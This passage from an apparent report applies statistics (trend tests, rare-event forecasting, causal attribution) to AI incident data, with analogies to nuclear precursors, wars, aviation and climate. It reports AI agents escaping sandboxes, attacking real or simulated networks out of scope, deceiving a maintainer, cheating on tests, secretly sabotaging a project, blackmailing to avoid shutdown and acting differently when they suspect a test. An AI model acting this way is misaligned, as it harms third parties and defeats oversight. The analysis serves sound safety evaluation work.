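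Testing many groups of incidents creates the same difficulty. Hunter tested nine groups of precursors for a trend, and the only significant result was a decrease at one type of reactor, with a p-value of 0.05. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, at least one of the nine would reach that level about 37% of the time. Hunter's groups overlap, so this figure is approximate. The Bonferroni correction, a simple remedy, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With nine tests, the threshold for each is about 0.6%, which the decrease does not meet.

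An analyst who tests a database every month and announces a trend the first time p falls below 5% risks a false alarm with each new test. Dividing the 5% threshold among twelve planned monthly tests reduces that risk, but the resulting threshold of about 0.4% per test makes real changes harder to detect. A developer or regulator with few incidents may therefore do better to plan one or two tests a year.

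The choice of statistical model can have a similar effect. Abraham and colleagues found a rise in the self-driving incidents in AIID with one model (p = 0.007), but their straight-line fits gave p = 0.775. They note that the models use different time scales and warn against comparing them directly. But rescaling time does not by itself change a p-value, so the disagreement must have another source, such as the period covered or the form of the model. An analyst should choose the main model in advance and report the others too.

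### Events with a shared cause

In April 2024, one part failed in an emergency diesel generator at the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC recorded two precursors, one for each of the plant's reactors. Counting both makes sense for measuring risk, because the fault affected both reactors, but a trend test would count the one failure as two independent events.

AI incidents often share causes. Four of the six affected runs in Anthropic's review reached the same organisation, and several of the 2026 breaches shared a contractor. Suppose one fault caused both incidents in the first year of the earlier example, and three faults caused two incidents each in the second year. Comparing one fault with three, instead of two incidents with six, raises the p-value from 14% to 31%.

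The investigator can look for shared dates, suppliers, model versions and software, then run the test on causes as well as on incidents. With more data, a cluster bootstrap allows for shared causes without reducing each group to one event. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of AI in open-source bug reporting, used this method to draw 5,000 random samples of software projects, allowing repeats, and recalculated the result for each sample. Each sample included either all of a project's reports or none of them, so a result driven by a few busy projects would vary widely between samples.

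The method needs a reasonable number of groups, so for a small sample of explicitly AI-generated material, the researchers used exact conditional tests that compared reports within the same quarter. For three or four AI breaches, the practical choice is to list the causes they share and show the result with and without grouping.

### Extending a curve

A strong trend in the data does not justify a long forecast. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), the study behind the reported fivefold rise in scheming incidents, fitted a growth rate of about 47% a month to 152 days of counts. At that rate, incidents would increase about a hundredfold in a year, from an average of 10 a day in the last month of the study to about 1,000 a day.

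The count rose from 2 to 10 a day in about four months, or by 2 a day each month. A straight line through the start and end of the same data would therefore put it at about 34 a day a year after the data end. The two forecasts differ thirtyfold because they assume different growth over that year. The p-value for the fitted growth was about 10⁻⁴², but it concerns only whether the daily count changed during the 152 days of data, not which curve the count would follow afterwards.

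With only three or four yearly totals, many different curves will fit closely, so a close fit is weak support for a forecast. A reason to expect growth, such as a planned increase in the number of users, is better support. An analyst who must forecast should show several plausible curves, keep the forecast short compared with the period observed, and publish it so that others can check it against later counts.

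### When a few events do most of the harm

Severity needs separate treatment because harm is often heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large events account for much of the total. Of the NRC's 74 precursors in 2015–2024, two accounted for about 65% of the combined risk. Leaving those two out would cut the average risk per precursor to little more than a third of its actual value.

Wars are a more extreme case. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset studied 95 wars between states. The sizes of the larger wars, those with at least 7,061 battle deaths, were consistent with a power law, a distribution in which the probability of size x is proportional to x^(−α). He estimated α at 1.53, so wars exceeding a given size become about 30% as common each time that size increases tenfold.

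Each tenfold band of war sizes has 30 per cent as many wars as the band below it, but they are ten times as deadly, so the band adds about three times as many deaths. The total therefore depends mainly on the largest wars. A power law with α below 2 has no finite average. Wars do have one, because the world's population limits their size, but an average from past wars could still change greatly after a war larger than any so far.

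AI incidents may follow a different distribution, but an average over court filings that had to be corrected, frauds and deaths would have a similar weakness. A low average over several years may mean only that the worst event has not yet happened, and a sudden rise may come from one disaster. The investigator can set a severity threshold in advance, count the incidents above it in each period and apply the exact test to those counts, instead of testing for a trend in average or total harm. The largest incident needs its own description, and estimates of future harm should allow for one larger than any on record.

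### How long a lull has to last

Claims that risk has fallen need the same scrutiny as claims that it has risen. If a company has a serious breach every four months on average and nothing changes, it still has a 5% chance of going a full year without one. A lull must therefore last about three times the average gap to be significant at the 5% level, assuming the analyst knows that average. If the analyst has to estimate it from only three breaches in the previous year, the lull must last nearly 21 months to be significant under the exact test.

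Some scholars call the period since the Second World War "the long peace" and argue that the world has become less prone to large wars. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) asked how long a lull in large wars would have to last to support that claim. He defined a large war as one in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625 deaths.

| Period | Large wars | Average gap |
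|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939, part of the period above | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

The gap between large wars roughly doubled after 1939. An exact test comparing 1823–1939 with 1940–2003 gives a p-value of about 10%. But scholars chose 1939 as the dividing line after seeing the data, so even this p-value overstates the evidence for a change.

Clauset avoided the problem by simulating histories in which the risk never changed. He kept the starting years of all 95 wars and gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical sizes. About 62% of the simulations contained a period that was at least as long as the long peace and had as few large wars, and about 11% contained a period as violent as 1914–1939. Neither pattern is unusual enough to show that the underlying risk changed.

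He then extended the pattern since 1940 into the future and compared it with further simulations. The lower frequency of large wars would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years before it became statistically significant. Even if no large wars had occurred anywhere after 2003, it would have become significant only a few decades sooner.

These results do not show that the risk stayed constant, because 95 wars give the test little power, as Clauset acknowledges. He concludes that any change was probably not dramatic. He told Nautilus, a science magazine, that a model with information on where wars were fought, who fought them and why might shorten the wait. Evidence about causes can also help when AI incidents are rare. If a company has removed the fault behind a series of breaches and confirmed the repair by testing, it needn't rely on the lull alone to judge whether the risk has fallen.

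The result also depends on the measure. Spagat and van Weezel, in *On the decline of war*, responded to Clauset by measuring battle deaths per 100,000 of the world's population. They consider this the right way to measure a random person's chance of dying in a war. Clauset objects that this method assumes wars grow in proportion to population, and that population has grown so fast that the method nearly always shows a decline. Total deaths and deaths per person measure different things, as do total AI failures and failures per use.

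### Near misses as extra data

When serious accidents are too rare to show a trend, investigators can study events that might have become serious, as the NRC's precursor programme does. Nuclear plants must report certain events, and NRC staff screen the reports for those that deserve analysis. In 2024 they received 165 reports, ruled out 141 in the first screening and analysed the other 24. They identified ten precursors, including one that came from an inspection.

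The analysis estimates how close each event came to an accident. According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page, if an event disturbed the plant, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability, which is the probability that the event, together with any equipment failures, would have led to core damage. If equipment was out of order but nothing disturbed the plant, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. They use models of each plant that represent how failures combine.

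| Probability of core damage, or increase in it | Classification |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor (for some disturbances the threshold is higher) |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor |

The programme thus produced 74 events to analyse over a decade. With that many events, a test has roughly 80% power or better to detect a doubling between the first and second five years, but it would detect a 30% rise less than a third of the time. Hunter found no significant increase in any group and took this as a sign that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight remained effective. The data make a large increase in precursors unlikely, but they cannot rule out a moderate one or show why the rate stayed roughly level.

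An AI developer could keep a similar record of agents that got past a limit without causing harm. For an agent that reached the internet during a test, investigators would estimate the probability that it would have gone on to break into another organisation. The estimate would depend on what the agent was trying to do, which credentials it could find and how quickly staff would have noticed. Without a well-tested model of how an escape leads to a break-in, the probabilities would be rough, and counting the escapes would be more reliable than adding up the probabilities.

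Near misses can mislead when their causes differ from those of serious accidents. Clauset could have greatly enlarged his sample by including civil wars, which were about three times as common as wars between states. He left them out because they have different causes and relatively few are very large, so a change in how often they occurred could have had nothing to do with wars between states. The NRC similarly excludes most simple reactor shutdowns in which no safety equipment failed.

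An AI agent's near misses may include both accidentally deleting the wrong file and deliberately evading a network restriction. Better instructions could prevent most of the deletions and make the total fall, even while attempts at evasion became more common. The investigator should trace each event from its starting fault to whatever stopped it, and combine near misses with serious incidents only if they share the early steps. The May 2026 escapes that preceded the Hugging Face breach meet this condition, because agents were already getting around limits on their internet access.

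Near misses can also increase because safety has improved. If a new monitoring system stops agents just before they cause damage, some would-be accidents become near misses. Suppose 20 attempts a year used to produce 10 accidents and 10 near misses, and the monitor now stops 18 of the 20. Near misses rise from 10 to 18, while accidents fall from 10 to 2. Counting all the attempts and the share stopped would show that the agents' behaviour had not changed and the safeguards had improved.

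## Compare successive models in controlled tests and project to real use

Counts of accidents and near misses depend on someone noticing the event. In a controlled test, the tester gives successive models the same task, decides how many times each attempts it, and examines the transcript of every run. Exposure is then the number of runs, and the tester records almost every failure, so a difference between models comes from their failure rates or from chance.

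Searches of company logs do not offer the same assurance, because they can miss incidents. Anthropic found three breaches when it first searched its own cybersecurity tests, but that search missed a set of runs with internet access. In August 2026 it found a fourth breach among those runs, dating from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

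### Keeping the test fixed

The quality of a comparison between models depends on how well the tester controls the task, the tools, the safeguards, the number and length of attempts, and the scoring. If an older model ran with its safety filters on and a newer one with them off, the difference in their results would mostly reflect the filters.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) show in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* how much the less obvious test conditions can affect results. In one experiment, they asked models to judge transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction. The correct label was always "non-compliant", but they told the judges that this label would help train future models not to refuse. Many Claude models, made by Anthropic, gave the wrong label. For Claude Opus 4.8, the measured rate of wrong labels was 50.0% with a limit of 10,000 tokens and 74.4% with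 a limit of 32,000, because the lower limit had cut off some replies before the label. For Claude Mythos Preview, a stricter definition of "non-compliant" reduced wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7%, but most of its replies then contained no valid label. A tester who changed the token limit or the definition between two models could mistake the effect for a trend.

Cheating also makes scoring difficult. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines cheating as reaching a goal by unintended or unauthorised means. AISI found that every model it checked for cheating had tried it, often without mentioning it in its chain of thought. A test that scores only the final answer would credit a cheating model with a skill it may not have.

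Capability and propensity also need different tests. To test capability, the tester asks for the behaviour and makes it as easy as possible to produce. In one such test, AISI's Zero Energy, the model has to take over a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted weakness. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate could still be as low as about 74%, but the gap from the older model is far too large to be due to chance.

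Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the limits of that result. A router error gave the models access to protected services that they should have had to work to reach, and nobody was defending the network. An error like this need not spoil a comparison if every model benefits, but it changes what success means. The result also doesn't show how often any of these models would attack a network without being asked.

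### Unrequested attacks by three OpenAI models

AISI tested that propensity in September 2026 and found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra, tested before its public release, completed an attack on software outside the scope of a simulated security test in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and no real system was involved.

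The percentages for Astra and Sol are consistent with 14 and 3 runs out of 48. If those were the counts and the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large in Astra's direction only about 0.3% of the time. The increase from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol is much less certain. With 48 runs each, a difference between no attacks for GPT-5.5 and three for Sol would happen by chance about 12% of the time.

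AISI also rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed, local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack, so ambiguous instructions do not explain all of its behaviour. Astra frequently requested permission before an attack. An automated reply left the decision to its judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval. All three models started from the same set-up, but only Astra received this reply, because the older models never requested permission. The reply may have encouraged Astra to attack, which complicates the comparison.

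OpenAI's safety overview for Astra, by contrast, states that the model is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Part of the evidence is OpenAI's simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI was assessing a product it was about to sell, but its finding and AISI's can both be true. A model can keep to its limits more reliably than its predecessor in everyday programming and less reliably in a long, difficult hacking exercise. OpenAI's average over ordinary tasks therefore provides little evidence about rare, extreme conditions, and AISI's test provides little about average behaviour.

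### Ten runs out of 122

The September test followed a real incident at AISI. In July 2026 the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times, with seven models, to compare two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of these runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations, and it catalogued 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

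| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions | 95% interval for the share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 | about 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 | about 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% to about 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 | about 4% to 15% |

The intervals assume that the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, and AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from a single sustained line of activity. The 122 runs therefore provide less information than 122 independent trials would, and the true uncertainty is greater than the table shows.

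The overall rate of 8% also can't be used to estimate how often a commercial product would do this. AISI had told the agents to attack something, given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the intended scope, although agents also misbehaved when the prompt was correct. OpenAI adds that the prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not specify how agents could and could not use the internet. Few customers create all these conditions at once. The overall rate also depends on how many runs each model was given. If AISI had given Mythos 5 twice as many of the 122 runs, the rate would probably have been much higher with the same models.

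AISI did not design these runs to compare model generations, and the faulty prompts meant the task was not the same throughout. The runs showed that the behaviour was possible and gave AISI something specific to test for. AISI later called information from past incidents a valuable tool for assessing models, but warned that it does not help find kinds of failure that nobody has seen before.

### Newer models that do it less

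Anthropic also built simulated scenarios resembling its own breaches, AISI's incident and the attack on Hugging Face, then ran eight of its models through them. In one scenario, the model had to find hidden data and could do so only by going outside the permitted systems. Another gave models ordinary programming work that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of the sandbox.

| Claude model, roughly from older to newer | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
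|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic emphasises, but Mythos 5 was an outlier, so almost any successor would look like progress. In the hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions more often than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Attempts to leave the sandbox are more convincing evidence of improvement, because they fell with each new Opus model, from 56% to 15%. An analyst who compared only two models could report either a fourfold rise in severe harm (Opus 4.7 to Mythos 5) or a fall of more than half (Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1).

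Each model met a slightly different situation in these tests, because an AI "auditor" played the environment and the other people in it and actively tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic says the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, and it has reservations about using them to rank its models precisely.

None of the eight models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A result of zero can mean that the models are safe or that the test cannot detect the behaviour. Anthropic also tested a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to cheat for reward. This version attacked in 38% of runs, so the scenario could produce the behaviour in a model inclined towards it.

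Anthropic also has a partial explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour. It trained two versions of the model, one with exercises that reward stopping at a legitimate obstacle and one without them. Staff found the version without the exercises more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving them out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour. Propensity can therefore rise or fall from one release to the next depending on how a company trains each model, so the trend across past releases is a weak basis for predicting the next one.

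### The chimpanzee critique

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) questioned much of the earlier research. It compared studies of AI "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The best-known subject was a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who seemed to combine signs into sentences. Herbert Terrace, the psychologist who led the project, later studied the video recordings and concluded that Nim had mostly been copying signs his teachers had just made.

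Summerfield and colleagues, who include researchers at AISI, see similar weaknesses in the scheming literature. Researchers rely on a few striking transcripts, often without a control condition to rule out more ordinary explanations. They use words such as "wants" and "believes" when the evidence shows only what a model wrote. Some also tell a model to pursue a goal at all costs, then present the result as something it is inclined to do. If a model deceives after being pushed to, we learn that it can deceive, but not how likely it is to do so in ordinary conditions.

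One reply is that a single case can show that a behaviour is possible, as AISI's July incident did for sustained deception that nobody had requested. The critique applies to claims that the behaviour is common or growing.

Another reply is that researchers have since added controls. Lynch and colleagues changed one sentence of the prompt in their labelling experiment and kept the transcripts the same. When told that "non-compliant" labels would train away refusals, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time, compared with 3.3% when told that "compliant" labels would be used as the negative examples. A general inability to apply the labels cannot explain that difference. AISI's September test partly addresses the complaint about propensity. Its instructions did not request the out-of-scope attacks, although the difficult task and the missing filters still made them more likely.

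Anthropic's later experience supports the warning about "beliefs". In July it explained its breaches partly by saying its models had believed they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models had written.

Even with controls, many of these studies are better for finding failures than for measuring trends. Lynch and colleagues also tested whether models would secretly sabotage a research project they had objected to, running the scenario 20 times per model. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 runs and hid the intervention in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention once, and the other ten models never did. But a model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of about 14%, and Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs are not enough to rank models. They had also refined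 the scenario mainly against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a model that did well may have a weakness that nobody looked for.

This search also makes improvement on old tests hard to interpret. Lynch and colleagues cite substantial progress on the tests Anthropic published in 2025, in which models resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Their study then found four other kinds of failure in 2026 models. The progress is good evidence that the old failure became rarer, but the new failures are not evidence that models got worse, because nobody had tested the 2025 models on the same scenarios.

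### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, which AISI names as the main limitation of its September results. The test would understate the risk if the model behaves well only when observed, and overstate it if the model takes more liberties because it thinks nothing is real.

Anthropic's results fit the second pattern. In every run of the hacking exercise where a model took a severely harmful action, it had indicated that the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as a simulation in 76% of those runs. In the rest, it treated the infrastructure as real but described the people as bots or actors. The models were right because Anthropic had built a simulation, but during the actual breaches Mythos 5 wrongly described the real internet in the same way.

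Recognition can create a false trend if newer models are better at it. Suppose two models behave identically, attacking in 40% of runs when they take the environment for a simulation and in 2% when they do not. The older model recognises the simulation in 10% of runs and the newer one in 70%:

older model: 0.10 × 40% + 0.90 × 2% = 5.8%

newer model: 0.70 × 40% + 0.30 × 2% = 28.6%

These invented figures come close to AISI's 6.3% and 29.2%. They show that recognition could produce a gap of that size with no change in how either model would treat a real target, but they do not show that recognition explains AISI's result.

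A tester can report separate rates for runs in which the model says it may be in a test and runs in which it does not. Lynch and colleagues did this for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which said so in 12 of its 20 runs. It covertly sabotaged the project in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to mean much. Models do not always write down their suspicion, so this split can put some runs in the wrong group.

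Replays are more informative when the evidence is changed. Anthropic replayed the transcript of the breach by Opus 4.7 from selected points, adding one clue at a time. Without changes, the model went on to act against the real company in about 69% of replays. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and a direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. Evidence about permission therefore affected this model much more than evidence that the company was real. With Mythos 5, hints that the target was real barely changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

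### From a test rate to real use

Suppose a test gives a trustworthy failure rate. If each session fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n sessions is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Sessions | Chance of at least one failure if p is one in a million |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

A company that grows from 100,000 sessions to 10 million should expect its first incident even if the model has not changed, so a first incident after rapid growth is poor evidence that the model has become more dangerous.

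The harder step is getting from the test to p. Test conditions are usually much harsher than ordinary use, so the analyst has to estimate how often similar conditions arise and how often safeguards would stop the failure:

p = share of sessions with similar conditions × failure rate in the test × share of failures that safeguards miss

If Astra's rate is 29%, one session in 100,000 resembles AISI's test, and safeguards miss 1% of attacks, then p is about 3 in 100 million. Over 10 million sessions, the chance of at least one attack that safeguards miss is 25%. If similar conditions are ten times as common, it is about 94%. Only the 29% was measured. Anthropic says it does not know how often the conditions behind its own results, such as an impossible task or unclear authorisation, occur in real use. Developers could estimate this from their logs, which would improve projections more than another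 hundred test runs.

Comparing two models requires fewer assumptions than estimating the absolute number of attacks. If conditions and safeguards stay the same, their effects cancel out when the analyst divides one model's p by the other's. On AISI's figures, Astra would then produce about 4.6 times as many of these attacks per session as GPT-5.6 Sol. These effects don't cancel out if the new model has better filters or if customers give it riskier work, and both are common when a company releases a more capable model.

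### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A test of 150 runs will usually miss a failure that happens once in 100,000 sessions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) addresses this problem by estimating how often a model would fail if someone repeated each test query many times, rather than recording only whether it fails once. Most queries have a tiny probability of causing a failure, but a few are much riskier, and those few show how the risk grows as a model receives more queries.

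The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the highest flood in a century from a shorter record. Let p_max be the failure probability of the riskiest query among n. Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the upper tail of the scores −log(−log p), and the fitted line implies that:

−log p_max ≈ C × n^(−k)

C and k are constants that the analyst estimates from the test. Each tenfold increase in queries therefore multiplies −log p_max by the same fraction. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 queries has a failure probability of one in a billion, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in a million. In base 10, −log p_max falls by a third, from 9 to 6. Extending the pattern gives 4 for 10,000 queries, about 2.7 for 100,000 and about 1.8 for a million. The riskiest query in a million would then fail about 1.7% of the time, although the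 original test would almost certainly have recorded no failures.

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger sets of queries that they had not used for fitting. The method predicted the emergence of behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry or seeking power across up to 1,000 times as many queries. For misuse, 86% of forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is good for forecasts so far beyond the data, but at 100,000 sessions, a tenfold error can mean the difference between a 9.5% and a 63% chance of an incident.

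The forecast also assumes that real queries resemble the test queries, but people who search for weak spots will find the risky queries sooner than random sampling would. It treats queries as separate, which does not fit well with an agent that works for 30 hours and uses what other agents have left behind. The method forecasts how one model's risk grows with use, so each new model needs its own estimates.

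### Fifteen crashes from one accident

In 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) projected future crashes from a single accident. That October, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, an automatic system that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. By December, the FAA had estimated that if nobody corrected the design, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life, killing more than 2,900 people.

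One crash alone could not have supported that figure, because a count of one is compatible with rates that differ more than fortyfold. The FAA could make the estimate because investigators had already identified the mechanism. As in the calculation for AI sessions, an analyst can multiply how often a sensor fails, how often crews fail to cope with the result and how many flights there will be. The FAA assumed that the fleet would grow to about 4,800 aircraft, so most of the 15 projected crashes fell in later years, when many more aircraft would be flying.

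The FAA had sent airlines an emergency directive in November on how pilots should respond. After making its estimate, the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated again on a second 737 MAX, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, and the crash killed 157 people. Authorities around the world then grounded the 737 MAX. The public learned of the estimate in December 2019, when a committee of the US House of Representatives released it.

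The estimate was alarming over decades but implied little risk in the first few months. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean about one for every 9,600 aircraft-years. The second crash came about three months after the estimate, when fewer than 400 aircraft were in service, so the fleet had flown roughly 100 aircraft-years in between. At the projected rate, the chance of a crash in that time was about 1%. The FAA may have been unlucky, but its estimate was more likely too low, perhaps because it expected too much of the pilots.

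An AI developer would find even that estimate harder to make. The FAA was projecting the behaviour of a single design, and airlines record its flights. AI companies replace their models every few months, seldom publish the number of sessions, and often cannot tell which part of a model's training led to a failure.

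## Estimate how far a trend contributed to one incident

The FAA's estimate, made after one crash, was about others that might follow. After an AI incident, people more often ask whether a trend caused it. A higher failure rate does not directly answer that question, because it does not show which failures would have happened anyway.

Climate scientists have argued for years over how to answer the same question about floods and heatwaves. In a lecture, the climate researcher Alexis Hannart said that when a journalist asks whether climate change caused an event, the scientist typically replies that the question is ill-posed because climate change only alters the odds. Other scientists say "caused" when an event would have been impossible in the pre-industrial climate. Hannart asked why an event that was rare but possible in that climate should be treated so differently.

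### The attributable fraction and the probability of necessity

Let p₁ be the probability of an event with some factor present, and p₀ its probability without that factor. The attributable fraction is the share of the event's probability that would be absent without the factor:

attributable fraction = 1 − p₀/p₁

The ratio p₁/p₀ is the relative risk. A factor that doubles the probability has an attributable fraction of 0.5, and one that raises it fivefold has a fraction of 0.8.

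This compares two frequencies. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the probability of necessity, which concerns the event itself. It is the probability that the event would not have occurred without the factor, given that both occurred.

The two quantities are equal under two conditions:

- There is no confounding, meaning that nothing else differs systematically between the cases with the factor and those without it. If customers give a new AI model only their riskiest jobs, a comparison of incident records will blame the model for the jobs.
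- The factor never prevents the event. A newer model would break this condition if it sometimes noticed a warning and stopped where the older one would have carried on.

Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015) explain in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events* that if only the condition about confounding holds, the attributable fraction is the lowest value that the probability of necessity can take. Frequencies alone cannot determine the exact value, because nobody can observe the same event both with and without the factor (*Probabilities of Causation*, 2013).

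Hannart and colleagues distinguish the probability of necessity from the probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that adding the factor would have produced the event in a case where both factor and event were absent. In their example, a man fires a gun in a seemingly deserted public place and hits someone a kilometre away. The probability of necessity is close to one because there would have been no injury without the shot, but the probability of sufficiency is close to zero because such a shot would almost always miss. A court deciding who is to blame needs the probability of necessity, while someone planning for future harm also needs the probability of sufficiency.

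### How climate scientists built the method

After extreme rainfall in southern Britain in January 2003, the climate scientist Myles Allen proposed estimating how much human influence had changed the probability of such an event. To do this, researchers run a climate model many times under actual conditions and many times under the conditions that would have existed without human influence, then count how often the event occurs in each set of runs.

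Peter Stott, Allen and a colleague applied this in 2004 to the 2003 European heatwave. They defined the event as a summer at least 1.6°C warmer than average across Europe. They concluded that human influence very likely accounted for more than half the risk of such a summer, meaning it had at least doubled the probability.

Hannart and colleagues reworked the case to show how much the result depends on how the event is defined. They chose values from the original study's ranges, under which the heatwave would occur once in 1,250 years without human influence and once in 125 years with it.

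| Event | Probability without human influence | Probability with it | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A heatwave like this in the summer of 2003 | 0.0008 | 0.008 | 0.9 | 0.007 |
| At least one such heatwave in 200 years | about 0.15 | 0.80 | about 0.8 | about 0.8 |

Emissions were very probably a necessary cause of the 2003 heatwave, but almost certainly not a sufficient one. They were probably both necessary and sufficient for a heatwave like it to occur at least once in 200 years. Hannart and colleagues therefore think the cautious claim that emissions "only" changed the odds can be wrong, because it denies a causal link that the same data support.

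The 0.9 is only an illustration. Hannart and colleagues say they picked the two values behind it arbitrarily from the study's ranges, which were 350 to 2,500 years without human influence and 100 to 1,000 years with it. Values of 500 and 250 years would have given 0.5. The 200-year row also assumes that the risk stayed constant throughout, which they call unrealistic.

### Two verdicts on one heatwave

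In the summer of 2010, a heatwave in western Russia caused an estimated 55,000 deaths and cut the year's harvest by a quarter, according to the University of Oxford's *Russian heat wave 'had both manmade and natural causes'*. Dole and colleagues called the heatwave "mainly natural in origin". Rahmstorf and Coumou estimated an 80% probability that July's heat record would not have occurred without recent warming.

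*Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave* (Otto, Massey and colleagues, 2012) argued that the two findings were compatible. According to Payne's summary in *New Russian heatwave study solves climate conundrum* (2012), the size of the heatwave was within natural limits, but man-made climate change had made it three times as likely. One group had asked how many of the extra degrees came from warming, and the other how much warming had changed the probability of breaking a record.

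Both answers can be right. Suppose, for illustration, that July temperatures in a region follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2°C. The chance of a July at least 5°C above average is then 0.6%. If the climate warms by 1°C, the chance of reaching the same temperature rises to 2.3%. Warming contributes only one of the five degrees, so natural variation accounts for most of the excess heat. But warming also makes the event 3.7 times as likely, which gives an attributable fraction of 0.73.

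A misconfiguration and rising capability can similarly both help explain an incident. Anthropic said its models breached outside organisations after a misconfiguration connected supposedly isolated tests to the open internet. This explains how the models could reach real targets, but not whether a newer model was more likely than an older one to attack once connected.

AISI said that the faulty prompts in its July incident did not "fully explain the behaviours", since agents also misbehaved without them, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. So the faulty set-up was not necessary for the behaviour in every run. Finding out whether rising capability was necessary requires runs with other models.

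The parallel with Russia is inexact because the heatwave studies measured different things, degrees and probabilities, while both sides in the AI dispute usually make claims about probability. They disagree because one side imagines what would have happened with a correct set-up, and the other imagines what would have happened with an older model.

### A worked example from AISI's tests

In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. The relative risk is 29.2/6.3, or about 4.6, and the attributable fraction is:

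1 − 6.3/29.2 = 0.78

In 1,000 hypothetical runs, Astra attacks in 292 and Sol would have attacked in 63. If all 63 are among Astra's 292, then 229 of Astra's attacks, or 78%, would not have happened with Sol. If none are, the figure is 100%. The test does not show how far the two sets overlap, so if AISI's comparison was free of confounding, the probability of necessity was between 0.78 and 1.

That range is for the runs as a group and doesn't give the probability for a particular run, which may have had clearer instructions or an easier target than most. It also doesn't account for chance. If the percentages come from 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each, as they appear to, the 95% interval is roughly 1.4 to 15 for the relative risk and 0.30 to 0.93 for the attributable fraction.

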